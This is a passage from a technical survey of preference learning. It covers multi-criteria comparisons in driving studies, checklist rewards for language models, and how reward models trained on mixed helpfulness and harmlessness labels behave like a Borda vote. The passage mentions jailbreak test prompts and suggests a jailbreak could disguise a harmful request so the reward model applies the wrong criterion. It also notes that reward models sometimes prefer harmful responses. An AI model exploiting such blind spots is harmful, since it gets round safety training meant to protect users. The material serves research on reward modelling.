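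Bhatia and colleagues fixed two target sets before collecting the data. One required a score of at least 0.4 on collision risk, 0.2 on quickness and 0.3 on the other criteria. Its Blackwell winner, R1, mixed all five policies. The other required at least 0.25 on every criterion and a total of at least 0.9 for "less aggressive" and "less likely to collide". C misses this second target because only 11% of people found it quicker than B. E narrowly misses it because its two safety scores against C add up to 0.86. Based on the published shares, a mixture of C and E meets the target if about 29% to 33% of it is C. The winner for this target, R2, was 31% C, 65% E and a few percent other policies. Each share has a sampling error of about seven points, so these proportions are approximate.

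In the simulator, both mixtures drew a new policy every 18 time steps, in runs of up to 80 steps. A second group of 41 people compared them with the original five policies. R2 beat C by 27 votes to 14 (one-sided p = 0.03). Because the hypothesis was that at least one of the two mixtures would beat C, it had two chances to succeed, and correcting for this roughly doubles the p-value to 0.06. R1 did badly, with 71% of the group preferring C to it and 61% preferring E.

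R1 may have been an unlucky choice. Policy E and many mixtures each meet the first target, according to the published shares, and the definition of the Blackwell winner does not rank them. A and B, the two least popular policies, made up 24% of R1.

The second group's answers also test the averaging assumption. The values in the predicted columns below are averages of the first group's shares, weighted by the proportions of each mixture.

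| Question | R2 over C, predicted | R2 over C, observed | R1 over C, predicted | R1 over C, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% | 44% | 22% |
| More predictable | 44% | 61% | 45% | 32% |
| Quicker | 43% | 44% | 47% | 76% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% | 44% | 20% |
| Less likely to collide | 45% | 59% | 44% | 32% |
| Overall | 42% | 66% | 40% | 29% |

Several of the gaps exceed 20 points, while the observed shares have a sampling error of up to eight. So averaging failed on single criteria about as badly as it did overall. A car that keeps switching between C and E probably has its own driving style, which nobody could predict from watching C and E separately. Having different respondents in the two phases doesn't easily explain why the same 41 people found R2 calmer than predicted and R1 less calm.

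The vote is therefore decent evidence that people liked R2, but weak evidence that they liked it for the reason the theory gives. Based on the second group's answers, R2 came within one percentage point of its target and R1 missed its target by ten. This favors the theory, but with only two mixtures it could be a coincidence.

### Gains and costs of separate questions

Asking about each criterion separately removes the hidden weighting from each answer and preserves more information than asking for an overall preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an overall preference can be calculated from judgements on each criterion, but doesn't reveal which criteria an option met. If passengers later care more about speed, an engineer can change the target and reuse the old answers.

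People can still give inconsistent answers when asked about one criterion at a time. In the driving data, majorities found D more conservative than C, C more conservative than A, and A more conservative than D. A, B and E form a similar cycle on collision risk. The majorities in both cycles are 23, 24 and 25 out of 44, so the cycles could easily be due to chance. But "conservative" also mixes criteria, since it can mean driving slowly or keeping clear of obstacles, and people may weigh these differently from one pair to the next.

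Bhatia and colleagues can tolerate such cycles because they never fit a utility. The price is that they must estimate a separate share for every pair and every criterion, which makes 50 shares for five policies and five criteria. With d options and k criteria, the number of answers needed to get within ε of the smallest possible distance to the target grows roughly as

d²k/ε²

They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor. Twice as many criteria require twice as many answers, and the table gives no information about a policy that nobody has compared. The Gaussian processes in DSTS can make predictions about new designs, but they assume a utility for each objective.

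The list of criteria can also be flawed. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2020) objected that some criteria overlap, such as aggressiveness and collision risk. "Less aggressive" and "more conservative" overlap even more, since their shares differ by at most seven points on nine of the ten pairs. Equal weights on all five criteria therefore count calm driving at least twice. Leaving out a criterion that matters is worse, because no later weighting can account for it.

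Several reviewers also asked who should choose the target set. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether software could choose it, and Astudillo and colleagues list the need for a target set as a difference from their own method. Someone who can't say how much speed to give up for comfort may find it no easier to say what share of passengers a car should satisfy on each criterion.

### Checklists for language models

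Asking about one criterion at a time costs less when a language model gives the answers. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of chatbot responses on one principle at a time, such as factuality, toxicity or conciseness. Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle and combined their scores into one reward for training chatbots. Crowdworkers clearly preferred a Llama-2-7B model trained this way to one trained with a single preference model. When GPT-4-Turbo judged instead, the advantage shrank as the chatbots got larger.

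Williams tried several formulas for combining the scores, including a weighted sum and the minimum, and found no clear difference between their results. The benefit therefore seems to have come from asking simpler questions. A weighted sum of several reward models is still a single utility, so, like a single model, it can't represent a cycle of preferences.

Williams fitted weights for the separate models to people's overall choices. Only the sycophancy model got a negative weight, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. A developer who wants less flattery can change that weight without collecting new answers.

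A fixed list of principles can miss what matters for a particular question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which grades responses by criteria that physicians wrote.

| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
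|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

In all five cases, the judge gave each response one overall rating, so these figures show that naming the criteria helps, but not that judging each one separately does. A benchmark that grades by checklist may also favor a model trained with checklists. Gunjal and colleagues tried having the judge mark each item separately and adding up the marks with fixed weights. Overall, this worked less well than a single rating, and they warn that fixed weights can be brittle.

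One of their own checklists, for a patient who needs sodium bicarbonate, shows how this can happen. It has two essential items (the correct calculation and a safe dose), three important items, one optional item and one pitfall to avoid. Each essential item has a weight of 1.0, each important item 0.7, the optional item 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that meets every item except the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. A response that recommends the safe dose but omits two important items, such as the steps of the calculation, scores 3.9/5.3 = 0.74. A target set could rule out the first response by making the safe dose a requirement.

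*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared separate answers with a joint one more directly. It adapted the Blackwell winner to language models, again with a checklist for each prompt. At every training step, the method finds the checklist item on which the current model does worst against strong responses from the starting model, and trains on that item. This rule makes a trade-off that nobody has to state. If the model does worst on an item about formatting, that item takes priority over one about accuracy.

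Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used two benchmarks of chat and instruction following, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. As a control, the judge compared responses on the whole checklist at once and gave one joint score. A third version used an older method, in which a language model sets the weights for combining separate scores.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
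|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Separate scores, weighted sum | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| One joint judgement | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Separate judgements, worst item first | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Separate judgements scored five points higher than a joint judgement on Arena-Hard and essentially the same on AlpacaEval. The weighted sum did worse than the joint judgement on all three measures. That comparison is less controlled, because the weighted-sum method scores responses one at a time while the other two compare them in pairs. Still, it suggests that separate judgements help little if they are combined poorly.

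Zhang and colleagues also counted cycles in the judge's answers on 100 prompts. Cycles were less common on single checklist items than on whole checklists, but they were frequent on both when the judge compared many responses. A language model can therefore be inconsistent even about one narrow criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's scores can also depend on how a criterion is phrased and laid out.

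Target sets remain a research idea in this field. *Projection Optimization* (2025) trains a model to bring its average rewards on several objectives close to a target set. But *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that widely deployed RLHF systems don't work this way, and that Blackwell's guarantees don't apply directly to neural networks.

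A more practical obstacle is that every additional item requires another request to the judge. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of requests by checking only the items that best distinguish the current responses. If every response recommends the safe dose, for example, checking the dose doesn't help to rank them. With half the usual number of judgements, the method came within 0.1 points of a standard method that checks every item. But it assumes that all the items on a checklist are signs of one underlying quality. This is plausible for a correct medical answer, but not for comfort and speed, because a car often improves one by worsening the other.

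## A reward model trained on two labelling criteria at once

Asking about one criterion at a time helps only if the learner keeps the answers for each criterion separate. HH-RLHF, a dataset for training chatbots that Anthropic released in 2022, consists of conversations with two candidate final responses from the chatbot. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on all the comparisons has no record of which criterion a rater used. The raters together then act like a decision maker who considers only helpfulness on some queries and only harmlessness on others.

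Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what a reward model learns from data labelled under two criteria. They proved that a logistic fit ranks responses by their average chance of winning a comparison. In their experiment, the fitted model preferred a harmful response to a safe one about a quarter of the time. They first had to relabel half of the data because the original prompts largely revealed which criterion the raters had used.

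### A utility with a hidden input

To define hidden context formally, we give the utility a second input. A rater's utility for response a is u(a, z), where z stands for everything that affects the answer but that the learner does not receive. Each query comes with a new z, drawn at random. The rater picks the response with the higher utility and tosses a coin if they are equal, so the chance of choosing a over b is

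p(a, b) = the average over z of O(a, b, z)

where O is 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise.

In HH-RLHF, z is the criterion. It could also be the rater's identity or the day of the week.

Suppose raters are equally likely to judge a comparison by helpfulness or by harmlessness, and make no errors. A response that is better on both criteria then always wins. If one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, each wins half the time, however large or small the differences are. Comparing the two directly doesn't show which should get the higher score, so their scores depend on how they do against other responses.

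### Why a logistic fit counts wins

Suppose the learner sees every pair of responses equally often and gives each response a score û. It chooses the scores that minimize

−Σ p(a, b) log σ(û(a) − û(b)) + (λ/2) Σ û(a)²

where σ is the logistic function, the first sum covers every pair in both orders, and λ sets a small penalty on large scores (a *regularization* term). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation per response:

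Σ_c p(a, c) = Σ_c σ(û(a) − û(c)) + λ û(a)

The sums cover all responses, including a itself. We can count a as beating itself half the time because the model's prediction for that pair, σ(0), is also ½. Without the penalty, this is the earlier result that each option's predicted chances of winning have the same sum as its actual chances.

Now subtract the equation for response b from the one for a:

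Σ_c p(a, c) − Σ_c p(b, c) = Σ_c [σ(û(a) − û(c)) − σ(û(b) − û(c))] + λ(û(a) − û(b))

Since σ is increasing, every term on the right has the same sign as û(a) − û(b). The left side must have that sign too, so a scores higher than b exactly when its chances of winning add up to a higher total. Dividing the total by the number of responses gives the *Borda count*, the response's average chance of winning. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

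The theorem requires that every pair be equally common in the data, that there be enough data for the observed shares to match the true probabilities, and that the model can give any response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model restricted to linear functions cannot reproduce the Borda ranking. The penalty guarantees that a best set of scores exists, because without it a response that won every comparison would have an infinite score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty, an approach that works whenever a finite solution exists.

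HH-RLHF does not meet the first condition. It compares each response with only one alternative for the same prompt, so the reward model has to estimate from similar conversations how the response would compare with others. For such data, the theorem therefore describes a tendency rather than the exact ranking.

### How a third response can decide

When the context is a criterion, a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative in that context is its percentile on that criterion. If labellers use helpfulness and harmlessness equally often, the response's Borda count is the average of its two percentiles. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this kind of averaging can make a chatbot feel like "the safe average" even without explicit safety training.

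Percentiles depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a harmful request with a polite refusal or a full answer. The full answer is more helpful and the refusal more harmless, so they tie. Now add a botched answer, which is more helpful than the refusal but worse than the full answer on both criteria. The full answer always beats it, while the refusal beats it half the time, so the full answer gets the highest score. If the third response is instead a rude refusal, worse than the polite one on both criteria, the polite refusal gets the highest score. The raters' views of the two original responses are the same in both cases.

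### Borda count and expected utility

A natural alternative is to rank responses by their *expected utility*, the average of u(a, z) over the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings can differ even when a majority always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Their example has three options, which could be a detailed, a brief and a vague response to the same question:

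| | Detailed | Brief | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The detailed response has by far the highest expected utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer the brief response to the vague one, so the brief response has the highest Borda count. The Elo ratings of the three players were wrong in the same way. These percentages correspond to γ = 60% and δ = 90%.

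Raters can exploit this. If just over one in six raters in the largest group falsely claim to prefer the vague response to the brief one, the brief response's share against the vague one falls below 80%, and the detailed response ranks first. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of misreporting under the Borda count.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. In another example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Poorer students would benefit a great deal from the information, but their answers count no more than anyone else's, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. But counting intensity could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

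Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the options are numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, it is either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss, so the expected utility is still a and is highest at a = 1. The Borda count is a + 0.1 below 0.8 and 0.05 + a/2 above it. The option a = 1 therefore ranks level with a = 0.45, and options just below 0.8 rank highest. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count.

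The two rankings agree when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, adding to each response an independent error drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. Under weight switching the errors are not independent, because a change of criterion affects all the responses together.

In general, no learning method can recover expected utility from pairwise comparisons. Suppose option A is worth 0 to every rater, and option B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. B's expected utility is 1, so B is better. If B is instead worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the rest, its expected utility is −1, so A is better. Raters choose B half the time in both cases, so a learner could not distinguish them even with unlimited data.

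Logistic noise, which made the size of a utility gap meaningful in the first section, does not solve this problem. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the problem remains even with only two raters and two options. Suppose two raters together choose A over B 60% of the time. Both might have a utility gap of 0.41 in favor of A. Or one might have a gap of 9.2 in favor of A and the other a gap of 1.4 in favor of B, which gives an average gap of 3.9 in favor of A. As the choices of the rater who favors A approach certainty, the average gap grows without limit while the 60% barely changes. Procaccia and colleagues note that comparisons among enough different options can make it possible to tell the raters apart.

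### A distribution of scores for each response

If a single score hides disagreement, the model can report the disagreement too. *Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a distribution of scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ(a) and a variance v(a), and the chance of choosing a over b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b)))

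The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. In the categorical version, the network spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 for each response. The probability that response a wins is the total probability of all score pairs in which a scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

The variance would stay large even with unlimited comparisons if raters using different criteria disagreed about a response, so it does not measure a shortage of training data. It can be used to rank responses cautiously. Suppose a harmful answer has mean 1.5 and variance 2.25, while a refusal has mean 1 and variance 0.25. The model predicts that raters prefer the harmful answer 62% of the time. But the 1st percentile of the harmful answer's score distribution is −2.0, against −0.2 for the refusal, so ranking by that percentile puts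 the refusal first.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a statistic from regression:

r² = variance of μ(a) across responses / (variance of μ(a) across responses + average of v(a))

An r² of 1 means that the responses themselves account for all the variation in utility. Lower values mean that something else also matters.

Both versions treat the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, although raters apply the same criterion to both responses. For example, the values of the flat on Mill Lane and the more expensive flat next door both depend heavily on how much the commute matters that day, but the decision maker always prefers the cheaper one. Independent draws from two wide distributions would sometimes rank the more expensive flat higher.

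The categorical version can also represent cycles, while the Gaussian version cannot, because with Gaussian scores the response with the higher mean always wins a majority. Suppose that, out of the ten available scores, design A gets 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B gets 1, 6 or 8, and C gets 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 5/9 each, as in the clinic's weighted-sum cycle. But all three means are 5, so ranking the designs by their means gives a tie.

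### What happened with helpful and harmless labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, as a reward model on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels, and on both together. They tested it on 187 pairs of responses from ChatGPT and Claude to jailbreak prompts, which aim to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response. A second test used ordinary prompts and measured how often the model agreed with human raters about which response was more helpful.

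| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
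| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model was the safest, ranking the harmful response higher in 7 of the 187 pairs, but on ordinary prompts it predicted helpfulness no better than chance. The helpfulness model ranked the harmful response higher in 98 pairs, so the two criteria conflicted in roughly half of the 187. The standard model trained on both sets of labels kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy but still ranked the harmful response higher in 47 pairs. If nearly all of those 47 were conflicts, it ranked the harmful response higher in about half of the conflicting pairs, which fits the idea that an even mixture of criteria makes the choice in such pairs close to random.

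The standard model scored the harmful response higher in 47 of 187 pairs. Both distributional models did so more often when they ranked responses by mean score, so learning a distribution did not help by itself. Ranking by the 1st percentile instead lowered the categorical model's count to 25, and the difference from the standard model is unlikely to be chance. The mean-and-variance model's count fell to 38, which is too close to 47 for 187 pairs to show a real difference.

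The cautious ranking may have favored safe responses because they still won almost half their comparisons on helpfulness, while harmful responses lost nearly all of theirs on harmlessness. If refusals had been much less helpful than harmful answers, their distributions might have been wider, and the same rule might have ranked them lower.

A developer who knows which criterion each rater used could train a separate reward model for each criterion and decide how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this option but don't report a test of it, so we don't know how close the cautious ranking comes to matching it. They also tested only the reward models' preferences and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

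The r² values fell when the two sets of labels were combined:

| Labels | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The fall in r² is consistent, but a single value is hard to interpret because 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and from a single criterion in the other. Ordinary rater mistakes also lower r². The comparison that revealed the mixture required a separate dataset for each criterion, which an analyst would not have if the context were truly hidden.

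### Was the criterion hidden?

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained a model on the original HH-RLHF labels, and the problem mostly did not appear. Raters had judged helpfulness mostly on harmless requests, and harmlessness mostly on prompts written to provoke harmful behavior. The combined model could therefore recognize the type of prompt and apply the right criterion. The prompt served the same purpose as the recorded context in the climate-control study.

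To hide the criterion, the researchers picked half of the dataset at random and had GPT-3.5 label it by the opposite criterion, so the figures in both tables describe an artificial mixture. They show that mixing criteria can make a reward model prefer harmful responses, but not that this happened in chatbots trained on the original data. A jailbreak might still work by disguising a harmful request as an ordinary one, so that the reward model applies the wrong criterion. The relabelled data cannot be used to test this, because its prompts no longer indicate which criterion was used.

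The relabelling also introduced a second kind of hidden context, namely whether a person or GPT-3.5 gave the answer. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original rater, the two agreed only 63% of the time, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. Even so, some of the disagreement in the combined data must come from the labellers rather than the criteria.

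The reward model and the test responses date from 2023, so the percentages do not measure how often later models would make the same mistakes. The Borda theorem applies regardless of the model's age, but its conditions are just as hard to meet with a newer network.

### Changing the voting rule

If a logistic fit amounts to a Borda vote, developers could get a different voting rule by changing the data or the loss. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose collecting several answers to each comparison and replacing them with a single majority label. Each response then either wins or loses against each rival, so its Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beats. Ranking options by their number of majority wins is called the *Copeland rule*. In the earlier example, the detailed response beats both rivals and comes first.

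Xiao and colleagues add that developers usually collect only one answer per comparison, which also makes every result a clear win or loss. They argue that ordinary RLHF therefore already respects majorities, which would explain why it works well. But this "majority" is a single rater, so if a different rater judges each pair, the detailed response wins both of its comparisons only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. This rises to 42% with three raters per pair and to about 96% with 101.

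Having many responses doesn't solve this. If a random rater judges each pair once, a response's expected number of wins is the sum of its chances of winning, which is proportional to its Borda count. With more responses, luck affects the total less, and the ranking gets closer to the Borda ranking of all the raters. The guarantee for single labels therefore applies only to the labels collected, not to what most raters would say.

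Majority labels are also a poor remedy for mixed criteria. If 51% of the answers concern helpfulness and raters make no errors, the majority in every conflict favors the more helpful response. The reward model would then ignore harmlessness except when two responses are equally helpful. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) make the same objection more generally in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They note that with two groups of voters, a majority rule must switch abruptly from one group's ranking to the other's when the majority changes, and that a compromise would be better in many applications.

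Procaccia and colleagues change the loss to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Without this change, if two near-copies of the brief response join the data, the detailed response's chances of winning add up to 2.4 and the brief response's to 2.3. The detailed response then moves into first place, only because the brief response's easy win over the vague one makes up a smaller part of the brief response's total. With the new loss, the three similar brief responses together count about as much as one. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies then have little effect on the learned scores. In a small test with language models as raters, added copies changed the standard reward model's output much more than the weighted model's.

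Some voting rules can't be implemented with any loss, because pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information. Suppose two raters rank three responses as B, A, C and C, A, B. Each pair of responses ties. The rankings A, B, C and C, B, A also produce a tie in every pair, but different responses come first. A rule that gives extra credit for first places depends on this difference, which the comparisons don't show. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points by rank, the Borda count is essentially the only one that pairwise shares can determine. The Copeland rule can also be computed from them, since it uses only the majority result for each pair.

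*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) encounters this limit in public rankings of language models, where strategic choices about which models to enter can raise a model's position. It tests a rule that gives a model 1/r points for finishing in position r, which reduces the largest gain from about 15 places to 8. But the rule requires a full ranking from each voter, so the implementation approximates the positions from the models' overall head-to-head records. Grouping voters into clusters first approximates the rule more closely, but the rankings become less stable as the clusters get smaller.

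The Borda theorem also assumes that the model can give any response any score. With unrestricted scores, if every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response always ranks higher. Hollender and Kraiczy study linear reward models, whose scores are restricted. They treat each principle, such as helpfulness, as a voter, and describe each response by a list of numbers from which the model computes its score.

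Such a model can contradict a voter's preferences even when there is only one voter. Suppose responses A, B and C sit at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the voter gives the first coordinate a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. Her scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so she ranks A first, then C, then B. The reward model also weights the two coordinates, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which lies far from the others along the first coordinate, so the best fit puts almost all of the limited weight there. Response C then scores about −0.01 and falls below B. With several voters, disagreements can limit the weights in much the same way without any explicit constraint.

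Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can also occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. For linear models, balanced data can prevent it. If the comparisons cover every direction equally and all have the same length, the fitted model respects every unanimous preference, as long as at least two voters differ. Equal coverage alone is not enough. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling the comparisons, but covering every direction may require new data.

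Dong and colleagues cite this work as showing that a reweighted loss can secure both unanimous and majority preferences. The current version does not support that claim. It proves the unanimity result only for the idealized data and shows that majority preferences can still lose even with that data.

### Learning several reward functions

Another option is to learn a set of reward functions instead of pooling the criteria into one score. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) do this in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, and the set should include a good function for each group of raters. They object that distributional preference learning gives each option its own distribution of scores and does not record which scores belong to the same rater.

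Suppose one visitor to a city values the museum and the gallery at 1 and the beach at 0, and another values the museum and the gallery at 0 and the beach at 1. Each place then has the same distribution of values, half 0 and half 1. A day at the museum and the gallery is worth 2 to the first visitor and 0 to the second, while a day at the gallery and the beach is worth 1 to each. The second plan is fairer, but the distributions for the individual places cannot show this. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this matters less when a chatbot gives one response at a time.

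Their method keeps a pool of candidate reward functions and selects from it as follows:

1. Put the raters' answers in a random order.
2. Take the first answer and discard every candidate that disagrees with it. If all of them disagree, keep them all.
3. Continue through the answers until one candidate remains or the answers run out.
4. Repeat with new random orders to fill the next pool, then change each candidate slightly and start again.

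When answers conflict, the one that comes first in the order takes priority, so different orders select candidates that suit different groups. The method needs no labels showing which group gave which answer. In the simulation with a hidden coin toss, it recovered a suitable reward function for each outcome. In a simulated maze, it produced some policies that used the upper door and others that used the lower one, to suit two groups with opposite preferences. A set of policies trained in the usual way served only one group.

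On the same jailbreak test, the average of the learned reward functions was higher for the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. Ranking by the 10th percentile of the reward functions reduced this to 15.0%, with 65.7% accuracy on helpfulness. The harmful response ranked higher in 28 pairs, compared with 25 for the cautious categorical model, and this difference is too small to show which method is better. The new method has a practical advantage because it adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model and takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

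The learner still has to choose among the reward functions or combine them. In the coin-toss simulation, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose one for each group using additional answers from that group, about 2% as many as in the training data. The theory behind the set of reward functions assumes that raters make no errors, and the selection rule is sensitive to them. A single mistaken answer near the start of the order can eliminate every candidate that suits a group, if at least one other candidate matches that answer. Dubey and colleagues' archetypes also keep different weightings separate, but their model allows for errors.

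## Raters who disagree with themselves

Learning a separate reward function for each group of raters makes sense only if raters stay in their groups. A developer could check this by asking raters the same question twice, but preference datasets seldom contain such repeats. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two datasets in which the same person had scored similar or identical items, and the scores often differed widely. Carelessness, indifference, a change of mind, or a change in how the rater weighs different considerations could each produce such differences, and each calls for a different remedy.

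### Two scores from the same person

PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Both use a scale of about 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, using a small language model to measure how similar two texts are, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which has some exact repeats, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has none. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

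| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

In PRISM, the median rater looks far more inconsistent than the dataset as a whole because many raters had only a few similar pairs. At least half of the raters were inconsistent on 56% or more of their pairs, but they can account for at most 241 of the 683 pairs, because only 136 pairs are inconsistent. Their individual percentages are rough, since a rater with two pairs can only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

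The PluriHarms figure has a different problem. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request more harmful. In one of these four pairs, one request asks how a school records grades and the other, more intrusively, asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In 106 cases, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. The detailed analysis counts these cases as consistent, but the table includes them in its 240 inconsistent pairs.

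The three remaining pairs ask for the same thing in different words, so they are a better test of framing. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average score for the reactor pair fell by 15 points from one wording to the other, so many raters must have changed their scores in the same direction. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages differed by only one point because the changes nearly cancelled out.

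PRISM allows a stricter retest. In 44 of its inconsistent pairs, both scores came from the same person rating the same response to the same prompt from the same chatbot. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the cases don't show how common such differences are.

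None of these checks repeats a pairwise query. Suppose a rater gives two responses 60 and 40 on Monday, then 80 and 60 on Thursday because she is in a better mood. Both scores rise by 20 points, but she would choose the same response each time. Another rater might score two responses 52 and 50, then 50 and 52. She passes the 15-point test, although her choice would have reversed. The rates in the table therefore can't be converted into rates of reversed choices. More widely used datasets can't provide those rates either, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

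In PluriHarms, leaving out the most inconsistent raters also reversed the majority's judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. The abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

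The gap between the halves may partly be an artifact of the scale. A rater who gives 95 to every dangerous request has little room to contradict herself, while one who scores around 50 can easily vary by 15 points. High scores could therefore make a rater look consistent, and filtering would then favor severe raters rather than careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

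### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose a rater compares a frank comment on a poem with a tactful one, and prefers the frank comment in the morning but the tactful one in the afternoon. She may have made a random slip, such as misreading a comment or clicking the wrong button. She may have no settled preference and have chosen only because the form required an answer. She may have made a lasting change in her values and now care more about tact. Or tact may have mattered more to her at that moment, and frankness may matter more again at the next query.

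A single reversal fits all four explanations, but they predict different things if a researcher adds the right queries:

| Explanation | Same query minutes later | Same query weeks later | One response better on every criterion | "No preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Occasional reversals | Occasional reversals | Sometimes picks the worse one | Rarely uses it |
| No settled preference | Reverses about half the time | Reverses about half the time | Picks the better one | Often uses it |
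| Lasting change of mind | Same answer | May reverse, then stays reversed | Picks the better one | Rarely uses it |
| New weights at every query | Reverses when criteria conflict | Reverses when criteria conflict | Picks the better one | Rarely uses it |

These are idealized cases. Someone without a settled preference may follow the wording or pick whichever response comes first, so she would look consistent until the researcher changed the order. A rater's weights may also last for an hour rather than a single query. She would then look as if she had changed her mind, and only further repeats would show her changing back.

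Survey research gives good reason to take the second explanation seriously. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse (1964), who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. They also note that answers change a lot when surveys offer a "don't know" option.

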